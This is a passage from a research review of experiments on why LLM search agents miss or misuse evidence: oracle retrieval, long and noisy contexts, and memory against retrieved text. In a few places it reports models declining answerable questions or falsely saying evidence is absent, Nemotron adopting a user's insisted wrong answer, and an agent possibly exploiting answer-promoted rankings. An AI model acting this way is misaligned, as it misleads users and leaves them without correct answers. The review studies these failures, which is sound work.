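Imperfect retrieval explains only part of the step from 35.4% to 93.5%, because the oracle condition gave GPT-4.1 longer texts as well as more documents. When it searched, GPT-4.1 saw only the first 512 tokens of each result. The oracle prompt must have contained much longer texts, because six snippets of that length would never have overflowed Qwen3-32B's context window. The 8 points that GPT-4.1 gained when it could open documents during a search give a rough idea of how much of the step comes from reading whole documents.

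The oracle prompt is still long, at roughly 40,000 tokens for six documents averaging about 5,200 words each. The agents that Liu and colleagues studied finished with median contexts of 52,000 to 86,000 tokens. The contents differ more than the length does, because an oracle prompt contains only documents relevant to the question and nothing meant to mislead. Performance under those conditions can be a poor guide to performance elsewhere. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that plants misleading evidence, one agent's score fell from 81.7% to 15.7%.

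The choice of documents also reveals part of the answer. The bread question asks for the title of a publication, and the oracle prompt would contain only one publication, so the model could copy its title without checking any of the clues about the authors. An agent that does its own searching may have to choose among thirty papers about food.

A second oracle experiment gives some support to this worry. Liu and colleagues removed the search tools and gave GPT-4o the documents for each BrowseComp-Plus question. It answered 87.5% correctly with all the evidence documents and 87.4% with only the gold documents. On average, the second condition removes more than half of the documents. For the bread question, it would remove the staff page, which is the only proof that one author worked in West Bengal. If GPT-4o had been checking each candidate against every clue, losing those documents should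 have lowered its accuracy. A less worrying explanation is that the gold documents may often confirm most of the clues themselves. Either way, the questions don't seem to require much verification once someone has picked out the right documents.

Liu and colleagues also conclude from the two scores that distracting material within the evidence set doesn't hurt the reader's performance. That is true for this set, but the additional documents all support the question, so they are very different from the near-misses that fill real search results.

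### A different model does the reading

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o, which was not one of the six agents in that study, as a common reader. They subtracted each agent's accuracy from the 87.5% that GPT-4o scored when given the documents. The difference was 13.4 points for GLM 5.1, the strongest agent, and 49.5 points for gpt-oss-120b, the weakest. They point out that this is a joint ceiling on retrieval and reading, because the experiment replaces the reader as well as supplying the documents. If GPT-4o reads better than gpt-oss-120b, part of the 49.5 points comes from reading rather than search. The 13.4 points would underestimate what GLM 5.1 loses through search if it reads better than GPT-4o.

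Subtracting every agent's accuracy from the same number also merely reverses their ranking, so the differences are no more informative than accuracy about why an agent fails.

Models can score higher than GPT-4o's 87.5% on the benchmark. GPT-4.1 failed only about half as many questions in the earlier oracle experiment, although Liu and colleagues describe the remaining 12.5% as questions that even a strong reader fails when given the evidence. Agents that search for themselves have since passed GPT-4o's score too. Mixedbread's *Closing the Oracle Gap for Your Agents* reports that an agent scored 90.5% on BrowseComp-Plus when it used the company's own search product and could open whole documents, and 87.6% with a rival retriever. Mixedbread has an obvious interest in reporting a high first figure, but less in the second.

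An oracle score is best read as a limit for one reader under easy conditions. Suppose two agents both score 35%. One never finds the documents for the questions it gets wrong, while the other finds them all but loses track of them among hundreds of snippets. Given the same documents in a clean prompt, both might score 93%. So GPT-4.1's result shows that it fails on 6.5% of the questions even with clean evidence. The other 58 points could be any mix of retrieval gaps and utilization gaps that a clean prompt fixes.

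### Moving the answer to the top of the results

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent and its search loop and changed only the order of the search results. This addresses two of the objections above, because the agent still writes its own queries and reads the results itself.

The agents are Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained by reinforcement learning to search Wikipedia, much as Search-R1 was. For each query, a neural retriever fetches 50 passages, and the agent normally sees the top five. In the oracle condition, a program searches all 50 for passages that contain the correct answer string, moves those to the top, and keeps the others in their original order. If no passage contains the answer, the order stays the same. The agent then reads the top five and continues, so a better result early in the search can also improve its later queries.

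Averaged over seven datasets, the 7-billion-parameter agent's token-level F1 rose from 0.546 to 0.626 and the 3-billion-parameter agent's from 0.440 to 0.558. Token-level F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the reference. The order of the passages mattered much more than their number. The larger agent scored 0.612 with only one passage per search in the oracle condition, compared with 0.555 with ten passages in the ordinary ranking.

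Zeng and colleagues' oracle doesn't establish their claim that most errors of such agents come from retrieval rather than reasoning. The 7B agent was 0.454 short of a perfect score, and the oracle recovered 0.080 of that gap, or about 18%. For the 3B agent, it recovered about 21%. The rest of the gap could still be due to retrieval, because the oracle reorders 50 passages and can't supply a document that isn't among them. It could also be due to errors in reading or answers in the wrong form.

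String matching is also a crude way to find useful passages. Someone who asks where a film's director died first needs a passage that names the director, and that passage usually won't contain the answer. For a yes-or-no question, the program looks for passages containing the word "yes", which doesn't help identify useful ones. This may be why the oracle improved the 7B agent's score much more on PopQA, where one fact is enough (0.508 to 0.684), than on the multi-step dataset 2WikiMultiHopQA (0.556 to 0.584). On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the ranker that Zeng and colleagues trained scored 0.587, slightly above the oracle result they call the upper bound.

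In other respects, the oracle gives the agent too much help. The program uses the correct answer to choose which passages to promote, so a string that keeps appearing at the top of the results is a strong hint. The agent may have learned to exploit this, since Zeng and colleagues plot the oracle system over the course of training, which suggests that its agent trained on the promoted results. It stopped after 1.66 searches on average, compared with 2.62 for an agent whose ranker was trained beforehand and then frozen.

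Because there are errors in both directions, 18% is neither a minimum nor a maximum for retrieval's contribution. The experiment does show that small agents benefit from getting a better passage during a search, which a test with a clean prompt at the end can't show. But the agents get that passage as soon as they ask for it, without first reading dozens of useless results, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent deep in a failing search would still recognise the right document.

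### Tasks where the right documents are not enough

BrowseComp questions are hard to research, but the answer is usually easy to recognise in the right document. On other tasks, much of the difficulty remains once the model has the evidence. *Automatic Inter-document Multi-hop Scientific QA Generation* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1 on questions that draw on more than one scientific paper, with 100 questions in the oracle condition. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) has 133 questions about old US Treasury bulletins, and 62% of them need data analysis beyond basic arithmetic, such as a linear regression. Mixedbread reports scores on it for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The fourth row of the table comes from the banking benchmark in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026). The last column shows how much of the error rate disappeared when the model received the right documents.

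| Task | Model | Ordinary retrieval | Documents supplied | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | GPT-4.1 | 35.4% | 93.5% | 90% |
| Questions across scientific papers | Claude Opus 4.1 | 73.0% | 85.5% | 46% |
| OfficeQA Pro | Codex | 56.4% | 65.4% | 21% |
| Banking support | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.7% | 39.7% | 20% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the models and search tools differ. About 22% of the OfficeQA Pro questions also need a figure from outside the bulletins, such as a historical exchange rate, so the right bulletins may not contain all the evidence. Still, the results vary too widely for one from BrowseComp-Plus to represent search agents in general.

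The strongest counterexample is the banking benchmark, which tested some of the best models of early 2026. An agent handles requests from a simulated customer, following rules spread across 698 documents. It succeeds only if the bank's database ends up in exactly the right state. In the oracle condition, the agent starts with every document the task requires. On average, this is about 19 short documents, totaling about 5,000 tokens. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that these documents were sufficient. Even with this short, clean and complete context, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60% of attempts. GPT-5.2 succeeded on 32.7% of attempts when given the documents and 25.5% when it did its own searches.

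Two of the tasks show what goes wrong. In one, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank rejects any increase while a dispute is pending, so the order of the requests matters, but many agents follow the order in which the customer mentions them. In the other, the customer wants the savings account with the best interest rate. Some documents advertise a bonus for combining an account with a certain credit card. Another account pays more without a bonus, but many agents still recommend the advertised combination.

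The score reflects planning and care as well as reading, because the average task takes more than nine correct tool calls and a single mistake can spoil the result. These failures still count as utilization gaps, and better search wouldn't fix them.

Shi and colleagues also put the whole knowledge base, about 195,000 tokens, into the context of the models that had room for it. As in the oracle condition, the agent had every document it needed, but now they were mixed with others it didn't need. The best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded about 12% of the time, compared with about 33% when they received only the necessary documents. Both did better with their own searches than with the full knowledge base, even though those searches could miss necessary documents.

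## Experiments with long and noisy contexts

In the banking test by Shi and colleagues, the best models did much worse with the whole knowledge base in the prompt than with only the documents they needed, so the additional text must have caused the drop. Its length alone could explain this. So could the position of the needed documents in the prompt, other documents that looked just as relevant, or a difference in wording between the needed documents and the customer's request. Other researchers have tested these explanations more or less separately, usually by keeping the evidence in the prompt and changing what surrounds it.

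### The position of the evidence

In 2023, language models' sensitivity to the position of evidence looked like a serious weakness. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage that answers it. They mixed that passage with 9, 19 or 29 others that a retriever ranked as highly relevant but that did not contain the answer, and varied where the right passage appeared in the list. With 20 passages, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the right passage came first, 53.8% when it came tenth and 63.2% when it came last. It scored 56.1% with no passages, slightly better than when that passage came tenth.

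Lu and colleagues still cite this effect as one reason search agents overlook evidence. But it varied a lot between models even in 2023, and it has since become small. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design with 20 passages and 500 questions per language. The table shows the difference between each model's best and worst position in English.

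| Model | Year of test | Best minus worst position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2023 | 22.0 points |
| LongChat-13B | 2023 | 16.1 points |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 2023 | 4.5 points |
| Claude-1.3 | 2023 | 4.2 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2026 | 6.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 2026 | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 2026 | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | 2.1 points |

For GPT-5.2, the difference amounts to about ten questions, which could easily be due to chance. In Arabic, the difference was 6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 and 1.2 for GPT-5.2. These models answered without extended reasoning. Li and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models with reasoning, and those were even less sensitive to position.

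The newer test is easier in one respect, because Li and colleagues drew the other 19 passages at random, while the 2023 test used passages from a retriever. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Liu, Lin and colleagues also tried random passages and still found that models did worst when the relevant passage was in the middle.

Tests with longer prompts have given mixed results on whether the position of a fact matters. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, found that models generally did best when the fact they needed was near the end. *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which sells retrieval software, placed a sentence at 11 depths in the prompt and found that depth made no notable difference across 18 models.

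Position still matters when a model chooses from a long list. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models picked from up to 160 candidates, and most models, especially the smaller ones, favoured candidates that appeared early. Reversing the numbering made no difference, so the bias came from the candidates' order rather than their numbers. An agent comparing dozens of possible answers may likewise give the earliest ones an undeserved advantage.

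### Length without distraction

A longer prompt usually contains more misleading text, so a drop in accuracy could come from the length or from the misleading text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, separated the two. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and irrelevant essays in between. To check whether the model could find the evidence, they asked it to copy the evidence out word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B copied everything perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, as many as without the filler. Its accuracy on those problems still fell by 24.2%.

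The essays might still have been a distraction, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank space, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. This left only the evidence, the question and the distance between them, which the tokens' position numbers encode. The table shows accuracy without filler and with 30,000 tokens of it. The GPT-4o column is for blank space, because GPT-4o is a closed model and outsiders can't mask its attention.

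| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked | GPT-4o, blank space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 3 of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% | 100% → 100% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% | 87.8% → 80.8% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% | 82.4% → 81.4% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% | 68.3% → 65.2% |

The losses in the first two columns can't come from failing to find the evidence among other text, because the model had no other text to search. Du and colleagues link them to earlier work that attributes the problem to training, in which related tokens are rarely far apart. GPT-4o lost far less, and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics problems. The published results for a third closed model, from the Claude family, give identical numbers for two different tasks, probably by mistake. Length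 alone therefore seems to hurt mainly small models, though GPT-4o's seven-point loss in mathematics is hard to dismiss.

In a more natural test, Chroma asked models questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. The models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version, including those that reasoned before answering. Claude models had the largest gap, mostly because they declined to answer when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4, when asked how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes, replied that the history contained no dates, although it did. The test can't separate the effect of length from that of distraction, because the full histories also contained passages that only seemed relevant.

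More recent models still make many mistakes with whole documents. *DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave them complete PDFs averaging 51 pages and about 25,000 tokens of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 78.9% of the questions correctly, Claude Opus 4.7 76.0% and GPT-5.4 62.7%. Such documents fill only a small part of these models' context windows, so length is unlikely to be the main obstacle. *DocScope* found that questions were hardest when the evidence was spread over distant pages. When models had direct access to the evidence, the biggest remaining problem was extracting the facts correctly, often from tables and figures. Search results are mostly plain text, but the finding about scattered evidence applies to them too.

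### Near misses

Search results are mostly texts that match the query but don't answer the question. *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) measured how the damage these texts do grows with their number. The questions came from four standard datasets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Each prompt contained one passage with the answer and was otherwise filled, up to 128,000 tokens, with passages of 100 to 150 tokens. Some of these were "hard" distractors, which BM25 had retrieved for the question. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove any that contained the answer. The rest were either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated sentence about green grass and blue sky. The researchers kept the prompt length fixed and raised the share of hard distractors from 0 to 100%.

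For Qwen2.5-7B, on Natural Questions with the repeated sentence as filler, the first 10% of hard distractors caused 58% of the total loss. They would have caused only 10% if every hard distractor did equal harm. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in most combinations of model, dataset and length, including for Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest model in the main comparison.

They explain it by the way attention works. When a model produces a token, it gives every earlier token a raw score, turns the scores into weights with an exponential function, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. For passages of equal length, and ignoring the instructions, the weight on the right passage is roughly

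share = 1 / (1 + w × e^(−Δw) + h × e^(−Δh))

where w and h are the numbers of weak and hard distractors, and each Δ is the margin by which the right passage outscores that kind. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gao and colleagues measured margins of about 7 to 10 for the repeated sentence and 2 to 3 for hard distractors. They looked only at the small subset of attention heads, the units that compute these weights, that specialise in finding relevant text.

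With a thousand distractors and margins at the middle of each range (8.5 for weak distractors and 2.5 for hard ones), the right passage gets 83% of the attention weight if all the distractors are weak, 11% if 100 are hard, and 1% if all are hard. Most of the drop comes from the first 100 hard distractors. The real margins change with the mixture, and accuracy falls much less steeply than attention, so these numbers explain the shape of the curve but don't predict scores.

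Ten per cent of a 128,000-token prompt is about 13,000 tokens. An agent that receives five snippets of up to 512 tokens per search could collect that many tokens of near misses in five searches. For most of a long run, the agent would therefore be on the flat part of the curve, where another irrelevant result adds little confusion but still lengthens the context.

In another experiment, with two small models, Gao and colleagues shortened prompts of about 131,000 tokens by removing either hard or random distractors. Down to about 47,000 tokens, the choice made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the shorter prompt. Removing hard distractors was clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, when they made up just 3% of the distractors. A crude rule that deletes old results from the context could therefore do nearly as well as a careful filter, unless the filter is almost perfect.

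*UNREAL* (2026) also found that when the right piece of text was always in the prompt, retrieved distractors lowered the score more than the same number of random ones. The difference grew as more distractors were added. On a second benchmark, the model did better with a selection of pieces than with all of them, whatever the size of the selection.

Larger models are also affected. *Context Rot* paired a planted sentence about the best writing advice from a college classmate with sentences about advice from a professor, or about the classmate's worst advice. One such sentence lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the effect grew with the length of the prompt. Claude models tended to decline to answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. In *Beyond Reactivity* (2025), where agents must find a problem in a collection of work documents and resolve it, GPT-5, Claude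 Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same with 50 irrelevant documents. With 100, GPT-5 scored 0.377 on a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 0.293 and Sonnet 0.256. Doubling the number of documents also lengthens the prompt, so length may account for some of that difference.

Irrelevant documents can also stop a model from using what it already knows. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a test in which a model answered factual questions either from memory alone or with related documents that did not contain the answer. The documents cut its score by 30 to 40%. After training on examples with irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. The model can't have lost points by missing evidence in the prompt, because there was none. A search agent may therefore answer from memory less accurately than its closed-book score suggests.

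### Evidence in different words

Most tests with planted sentences make the evidence easy to recognise because it repeats words from the question. Hard search questions often share few words with the evidence that answers them. The one about the bread publication, for example, never mentions bread. NoLiMa, a benchmark that *UNREAL* also uses, pairs questions with evidence that has little wording in common with them. One question asks which character has been to Helsinki, and the evidence says that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model must know that the museum is in Helsinki, so it could answer wrongly because it missed the sentence or because it didn't know where the museum is. Chroma points out that 72.4% of NoLiMa's question-evidence pairs need outside knowledge like this.

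Chroma tried to isolate the effect of wording. For each of two questions, its researchers wrote eight sentences that answered it but resembled it to different degrees, as measured by five embedding models. They hid each sentence in essays or scientific papers, using prompts of eight different lengths. In short prompts, the better models did well even with the least similar sentences. As the prompts got longer, accuracy fell faster for those sentences than for the similar ones. The models could evidently understand the sentences, so the added text must have made them harder to find.

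The results are based on only two questions, and Chroma has a commercial reason to show that long prompts are unreliable. The models it tested are from 2025 or earlier. Given how quickly the effect of position shrank, the results may not hold for the systems that now top the BrowseComp leaderboard.

### When the context is sufficient

Most of these experiments assume that the prompt contains what the model needs, but with real search results this is often unclear. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. A judge can decide this from the question and the context, without knowing the correct answer. For example, a text that says Ali lives in Paris isn't sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it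 adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

This definition handles the bread example better than the gold-document rule. If an agent finds the abstract but not the staff page, the gold-document rule counts the failure as a utilization gap. Under Joren and colleagues' definition, the context is insufficient, so it counts as a search failure.

The difference is large enough to affect failure counts. On 115 difficult examples with human labels, checking whether the context contained the correct answer agreed with the labels 80.9% of the time. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the definition and one example, agreed 93.0% of the time. A human judgement about gold documents is more careful than a string match, but it also fails to detect missing supporting facts.

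On the same 115 examples, Joren and colleagues compared what models did with sufficient and insufficient contexts.

| Model | Context | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | sufficient | 84.1% | 14.3% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | sufficient | 82.5% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | sufficient | 85.7% | 3.2% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | insufficient | 9.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
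| GPT-4o | insufficient | 23.1% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | insufficient | 9.6% | 36.5% | 53.8% |

The sufficient group had about 63 examples, so the differences between the three models there mean little. But all three failed on around 15% of the questions that the context could answer, and these failures are utilization gaps by a stricter definition than the gold-document rule. Performance dropped far more when a piece of evidence was missing.

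The contrast was weaker on larger datasets, where Gemini judged whether the context was sufficient. On MuSiQue, for instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 83.4% of questions correctly when the context was sufficient and 49.5% when it was not. Some of the correct answers with insufficient context came from lucky guesses or errors by the judge. In other cases the context supplied one step and the model supplied the next from memory, so insufficient context can still be useful.

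The definition doesn't require the plausible answer to be correct, so a context that contains only an outdated or false answer counts as sufficient. A model that repeats that answer has used the context faithfully but still gets the question wrong.

### The dilution model with numbers

In Lu and colleagues' toy model of dilution, a model that can attend to T of N segments finds the one useful segment with probability T/N. A separate selector does better whenever its success rate, q, is greater than T/N.

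Suppose an agent has run 30 searches with five results each, so N = 150. Let T be 20, and let the agent answer correctly 90% of the time when it attends to the right segment. Its accuracy is then 20/150 × 0.9 = 12%. A selector with q = 0.6 would raise this to 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The selector improves accuracy once there are at least 34 segments, since 20/0.6 is about 33. With 300 segments, accuracy would drop to 6% without the selector but stay at 54% with it.

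The advantage looks enormous because the values of T and q are made up. Lu and colleagues never measure T. In their pilot study, accuracy fell as they added noise around the evidence, but any model in which noise lowers accuracy would predict that.

The 2023 position experiment allows a rough check of the dilution model, T/N, which predicts that going from 10 passages to 30 cuts the chance of attending to the right one to a third. MPT-30B-Instruct scored 31.5% from memory, 81.9% with only the right passage, and 58.7% with 10 passages, averaged over the positions tested. If it answers from memory whenever it misses the right passage, T/N predicts a score of about 41% with 30 passages, but the actual score was 51.2%. Gao and colleagues' results don't fit either, because under T/N a sentence about green grass and a near miss are equally harmful.

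A constant q is even harder to justify, because the selector also has to read all N segments. If it is a language model with its own limit, say 40 segments, then q is 40/N. Accuracy would be 24% with 150 segments and 12% with 300. That is always twice the accuracy of the agent alone, but it falls in the same proportion as N grows, so the selector doesn't provide the supposed immunity to noise.

The selector could avoid this by judging each segment separately, so that N no longer affects any single decision. But it would then wrongly select more segments as N grows. If it keeps 5% of the useless segments, it passes on about seven of them when N is 150 and about 75 when N is 1,500. The formula q × P(correct | evidence segment) doesn't account for these. Going by Gao and colleagues' results, they would be the most harmful kind of useless segment, because a selector's mistakes are likely to be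 near misses. Whether a selector helps therefore depends on how much better it reads than the agent does, which the fraction doesn't measure.

### From a fixed prompt to a running search

In nearly all of these experiments, the model sees everything at once, in an order that a researcher chose, whereas a search agent receives its text in small portions. When a search returns the right document, that document is at the very end of the context, next to the reasoning that led to it, and the context may still be short. The agent can recognise the evidence then and write it down. Du and colleagues tested a similar step by having Mistral copy out the relevant evidence and then answer from the copy alone. Its accuracy on mathematics problems with 26,250 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. An agent's notes don't remove the rest of the context, so they probably help less, but they do bring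 the evidence closer to the answer.

The agent's own queries should also reduce the wording problem. Once an agent guesses that the publication is about bread, it searches for bread, and the abstract matches this latest query even though it doesn't match the original question.

The same process can make distractors more misleading. In Gao and colleagues' prompts, the near misses are related to the question, but nothing suggests that one of them is right. An agent's near misses come from its own hypotheses. If it has concluded that the publication is about fermented foods, it will collect many documents on fermented foods that seem to support that idea and mention them repeatedly in its reasoning. When the bread abstract appears, the agent has to recognise the evidence and also give up a conclusion it has been writing down for twenty steps. A fixed prompt has no such history, so these experiments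 could overestimate or underestimate how often a search agent fails to use what it has found.

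## Experiments that remove or contradict the evidence

Experiments that supply the evidence, with or without distracting text, can't rule out that a model answers from memory. Other researchers have therefore removed the evidence, or put something false beside it, to see whether the answer follows the retrieved text or memory.

### How much of BrowseComp models already know

The simplest experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested six recent models on the BrowseComp questions without any tools. Each model had four attempts per question, and a question counted as answered if at least one attempt was right (pass@4). Scores ranged from about 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5.

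Pass@4 overstates how well a model knows the answers. If 44.5% of questions have at least one correct attempt out of four, as few as 11.1% of all attempts could be correct. The prompt also encouraged guessing, with instructions to commit to a best answer and to make an educated guess when uncertain.

Memory still complicates comparisons between agents. MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both scored between 70% and 73% with search tools, but the tools added 28.5 points to MiniMax's score and 49.4 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's.

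### Searching when the evidence is gone

In the next experiment, the researchers deleted every evidence and gold document from the BrowseComp-Plus collection and left the distractors and irrelevant documents. The agents could search as usual but could not find support for the right answer. All six scored much lower than they did without tools. They would have scored about the same if they had fallen back on memory whenever a search failed.

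| Model | No tools (pass@4) | Search with evidence removed (pass@4) |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

*LiveBrowseComp* attributes this to "intrinsic knowledge dependence", meaning that an agent guesses an answer from memory, searches mainly to confirm it, and searches poorly when nothing does. The researchers also found that most queries started from the model's own ideas rather than from retrieved text. They think a robust agent would disregard uninformative results and keep a plausible guess.

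But an agent may have good reason to drop a guess that it can't support. Averaged over the six models, a single guess was right at most 26.1% of the time and perhaps as little as 6.5%, so most guesses were worth dropping. The models were also instructed to guess when they had no tools, while the default search prompt included an instruction to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that followed both instructions would score lower when it searched, because the scoring counts "I could not find out" as a wrong answer. The published results don't separate such replies from false answers.

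*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly, 2026) provides some evidence that models do withdraw guesses. The researchers took BrowseComp-Plus questions that a model had answered wrongly from memory and asked them again with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. With the passages in its prompt, Gemma-4-31B declined to answer 383 of the 542 questions it had previously answered wrongly. Nemotron-3-Nano, another open model, almost never declined. Whether an agent in the blocked-evidence test abstained or picked a wrong answer from the distractors may therefore depend on the model.

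Pagadala and colleagues also ran two search agents on 100 questions with the evidence still in the collection and the correct answer in the conversation, worded as the assistant's own uncertain guess. Qwen3.5-35B gave the correct answer in only 46% of runs, up from 29% without the guess, and Nemotron in 34%, up from 13%. Some of the failures were runs without a readable final answer. Even so, these agents don't keep a guess just because it came first.

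"Knowledge dependence" is therefore an odd name for the blocked-evidence result. If the answers came from memory, the scores would have stayed near 26%. An agent may use memory to choose where to look, but the search results seem to strongly affect whether it keeps its guess.

To tell a cautious agent from a misled one, the scoring has to treat abstentions differently from errors. Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, propose such a score. They replaced the search engine with a language model that writes a new document for each query, which let them control how many documents were trustworthy, relevant and factually correct. With ρ as the product of those three shares, each run scores

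- 1 if the answer is correct,
- 1 − ρ if the agent abstains or runs out of searches,
- 0 if the answer is wrong or malformed.

An abstention scores as much as a correct answer when every document is false (ρ = 0), and nothing when every document is good. By the same principle, agents in the blocked-evidence test would get credit for admitting that they had found no support.

Rousseau and colleagues found that agents answered many HotpotQA questions from memory even when every document they received was wrong. Those questions cover facts from Wikipedia, which the models have probably seen many times in training. A guess at an obscure BrowseComp answer is based on much less training data, so it makes sense that search results change it more easily.

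### Questions about the last 90 days

To reduce the role of memory, *LiveBrowseComp* introduces a benchmark of 335 questions, each of which depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. Annotators started from recent entries in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports and earthquakes, after filters had removed anything widely reported. One annotator began with an eight-minute film released in March 2026 and asked for its title. The clues were that one of its two production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method that starts every cycle from zero, and that its director also plays the lead.

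Checkers then looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and discarded the question if they found substitutes for all of them. Three other people tried each question, and it was dropped if any of them solved it within 30 minutes.

Without tools, every model scored below 2%. With tools, the eleven models averaged between 28.0% and 43.2% over four attempts, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The drop was 25 to 40 points according to the abstract, but in the full results it ranged from 13.8 points for DeepSeek v3.2 to 35.8 for Seed 2.0, with an average of about 29.

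To check whether the new questions were harder than BrowseComp's, the researchers gave both sets to people who had not written them. These people used only web search and spent at least two hours on a question before giving up. They solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, which is good evidence that the two benchmarks are about equally hard for people.

Lost knowledge may not explain the whole drop. If it did, the models that knew most should have lost most, but MiniMax M2.5, which had by far the highest closed-book score, lost 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1, with about half that score, lost 34.1. Developers may also have trained their agents on questions more like BrowseComp's than like these. Leaks may also inflate BrowseComp scores from the live web, since papers, leaderboards and logs increasingly expose the benchmark's questions and answers, as *Superintelligent Retrieval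 Agent* (2026) points out.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such leaks on other benchmarks, mostly medical exams, and estimates that they raised scores by up to 4%. On the widely copied MedMCQA exam, Tongyi DeepResearch found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions, and it answered about 97.5% of those questions correctly. The agent can evidently use a page easily when it states the answer to the exact question.

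The *LiveBrowseComp* scores also show that these agents can search without much help from memory. They had almost none of the answers in memory beforehand, yet eight of the eleven did better than the human searchers. Memory raises BrowseComp scores, but the agents still find a substantial share of answers that they could not have guessed.

### A wrong answer already in the conversation

The main experiment by Pagadala and colleagues tests whether a model will give up a wrong belief when it is given the right passage, which removing evidence can't show. They first asked four open models all 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions without documents and recorded their wrong answers. They then asked the same questions with up to 3,000 words of passages from the evidence documents, always including one that contained the correct answer. The models had no search tools, and each question came with the same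 passages in every condition.

In one condition, the conversation contained nothing else. In another, the model's earlier wrong answer appeared as a confident statement by the assistant ("The answer is ..."). In a third, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. The table shows accuracy in each condition.

| Model | No earlier answer | Confident earlier answer | Insisting user |
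|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 96.5% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | 92.9% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 93.7% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 73.2% | 57.2% | 40.3% |

Three of the four models scored about the same when their own wrong answer was in the conversation, so the passages influenced their answers more than memory did. Nemotron's score fell by 16.1 points. It also had the lowest score without the earlier answer, which suggests that a wrong answer does the most harm when a model already has trouble interpreting the passages.

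When the user insisted on a wrong answer, Nemotron lost 32.9 points and gpt-oss lost 12.6, but they failed in different ways. Nemotron had answered 383 questions correctly from the passages alone, and it now gave the user's wrong answer to 166 of them. gpt-oss had answered 468 correctly, and it now declined to answer 34 of them and agreed with the user on only 19. Some of the refusals may be replies to the request for confirmation, because a model that can't confirm a claim may say so without giving the right answer. The speaker and the wording changed together, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss comes from social pressure.

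The passages always contained the text of the correct answer, but nobody checked that they proved it. This matters less because three models answered more than 93% of the questions correctly from them. A smaller experiment used short excerpts that a language model had judged decisive, and it presented the wrong answer as an uncertain guess. None of the five models tested, including Nemotron, repeated the guess in any of 180 responses, so clear evidence seems to overcome a tentative belief even in a weak model.

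During a search, the model first has to find that evidence. When two search agents started from a wrong guess, Qwen3.5 ended with that guess in 10% of runs and Nemotron in 21%. In eight of those ten Qwen3.5 runs, the search had returned a gold document, but the agent opened it in only three. None of the 21 Nemotron runs had returned one, so the agent had found nothing to correct its guess. The earlier test showed, however, that Nemotron sometimes keeps a wrong guess even when the answer is in its prompt.

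### Acting without a decisive record

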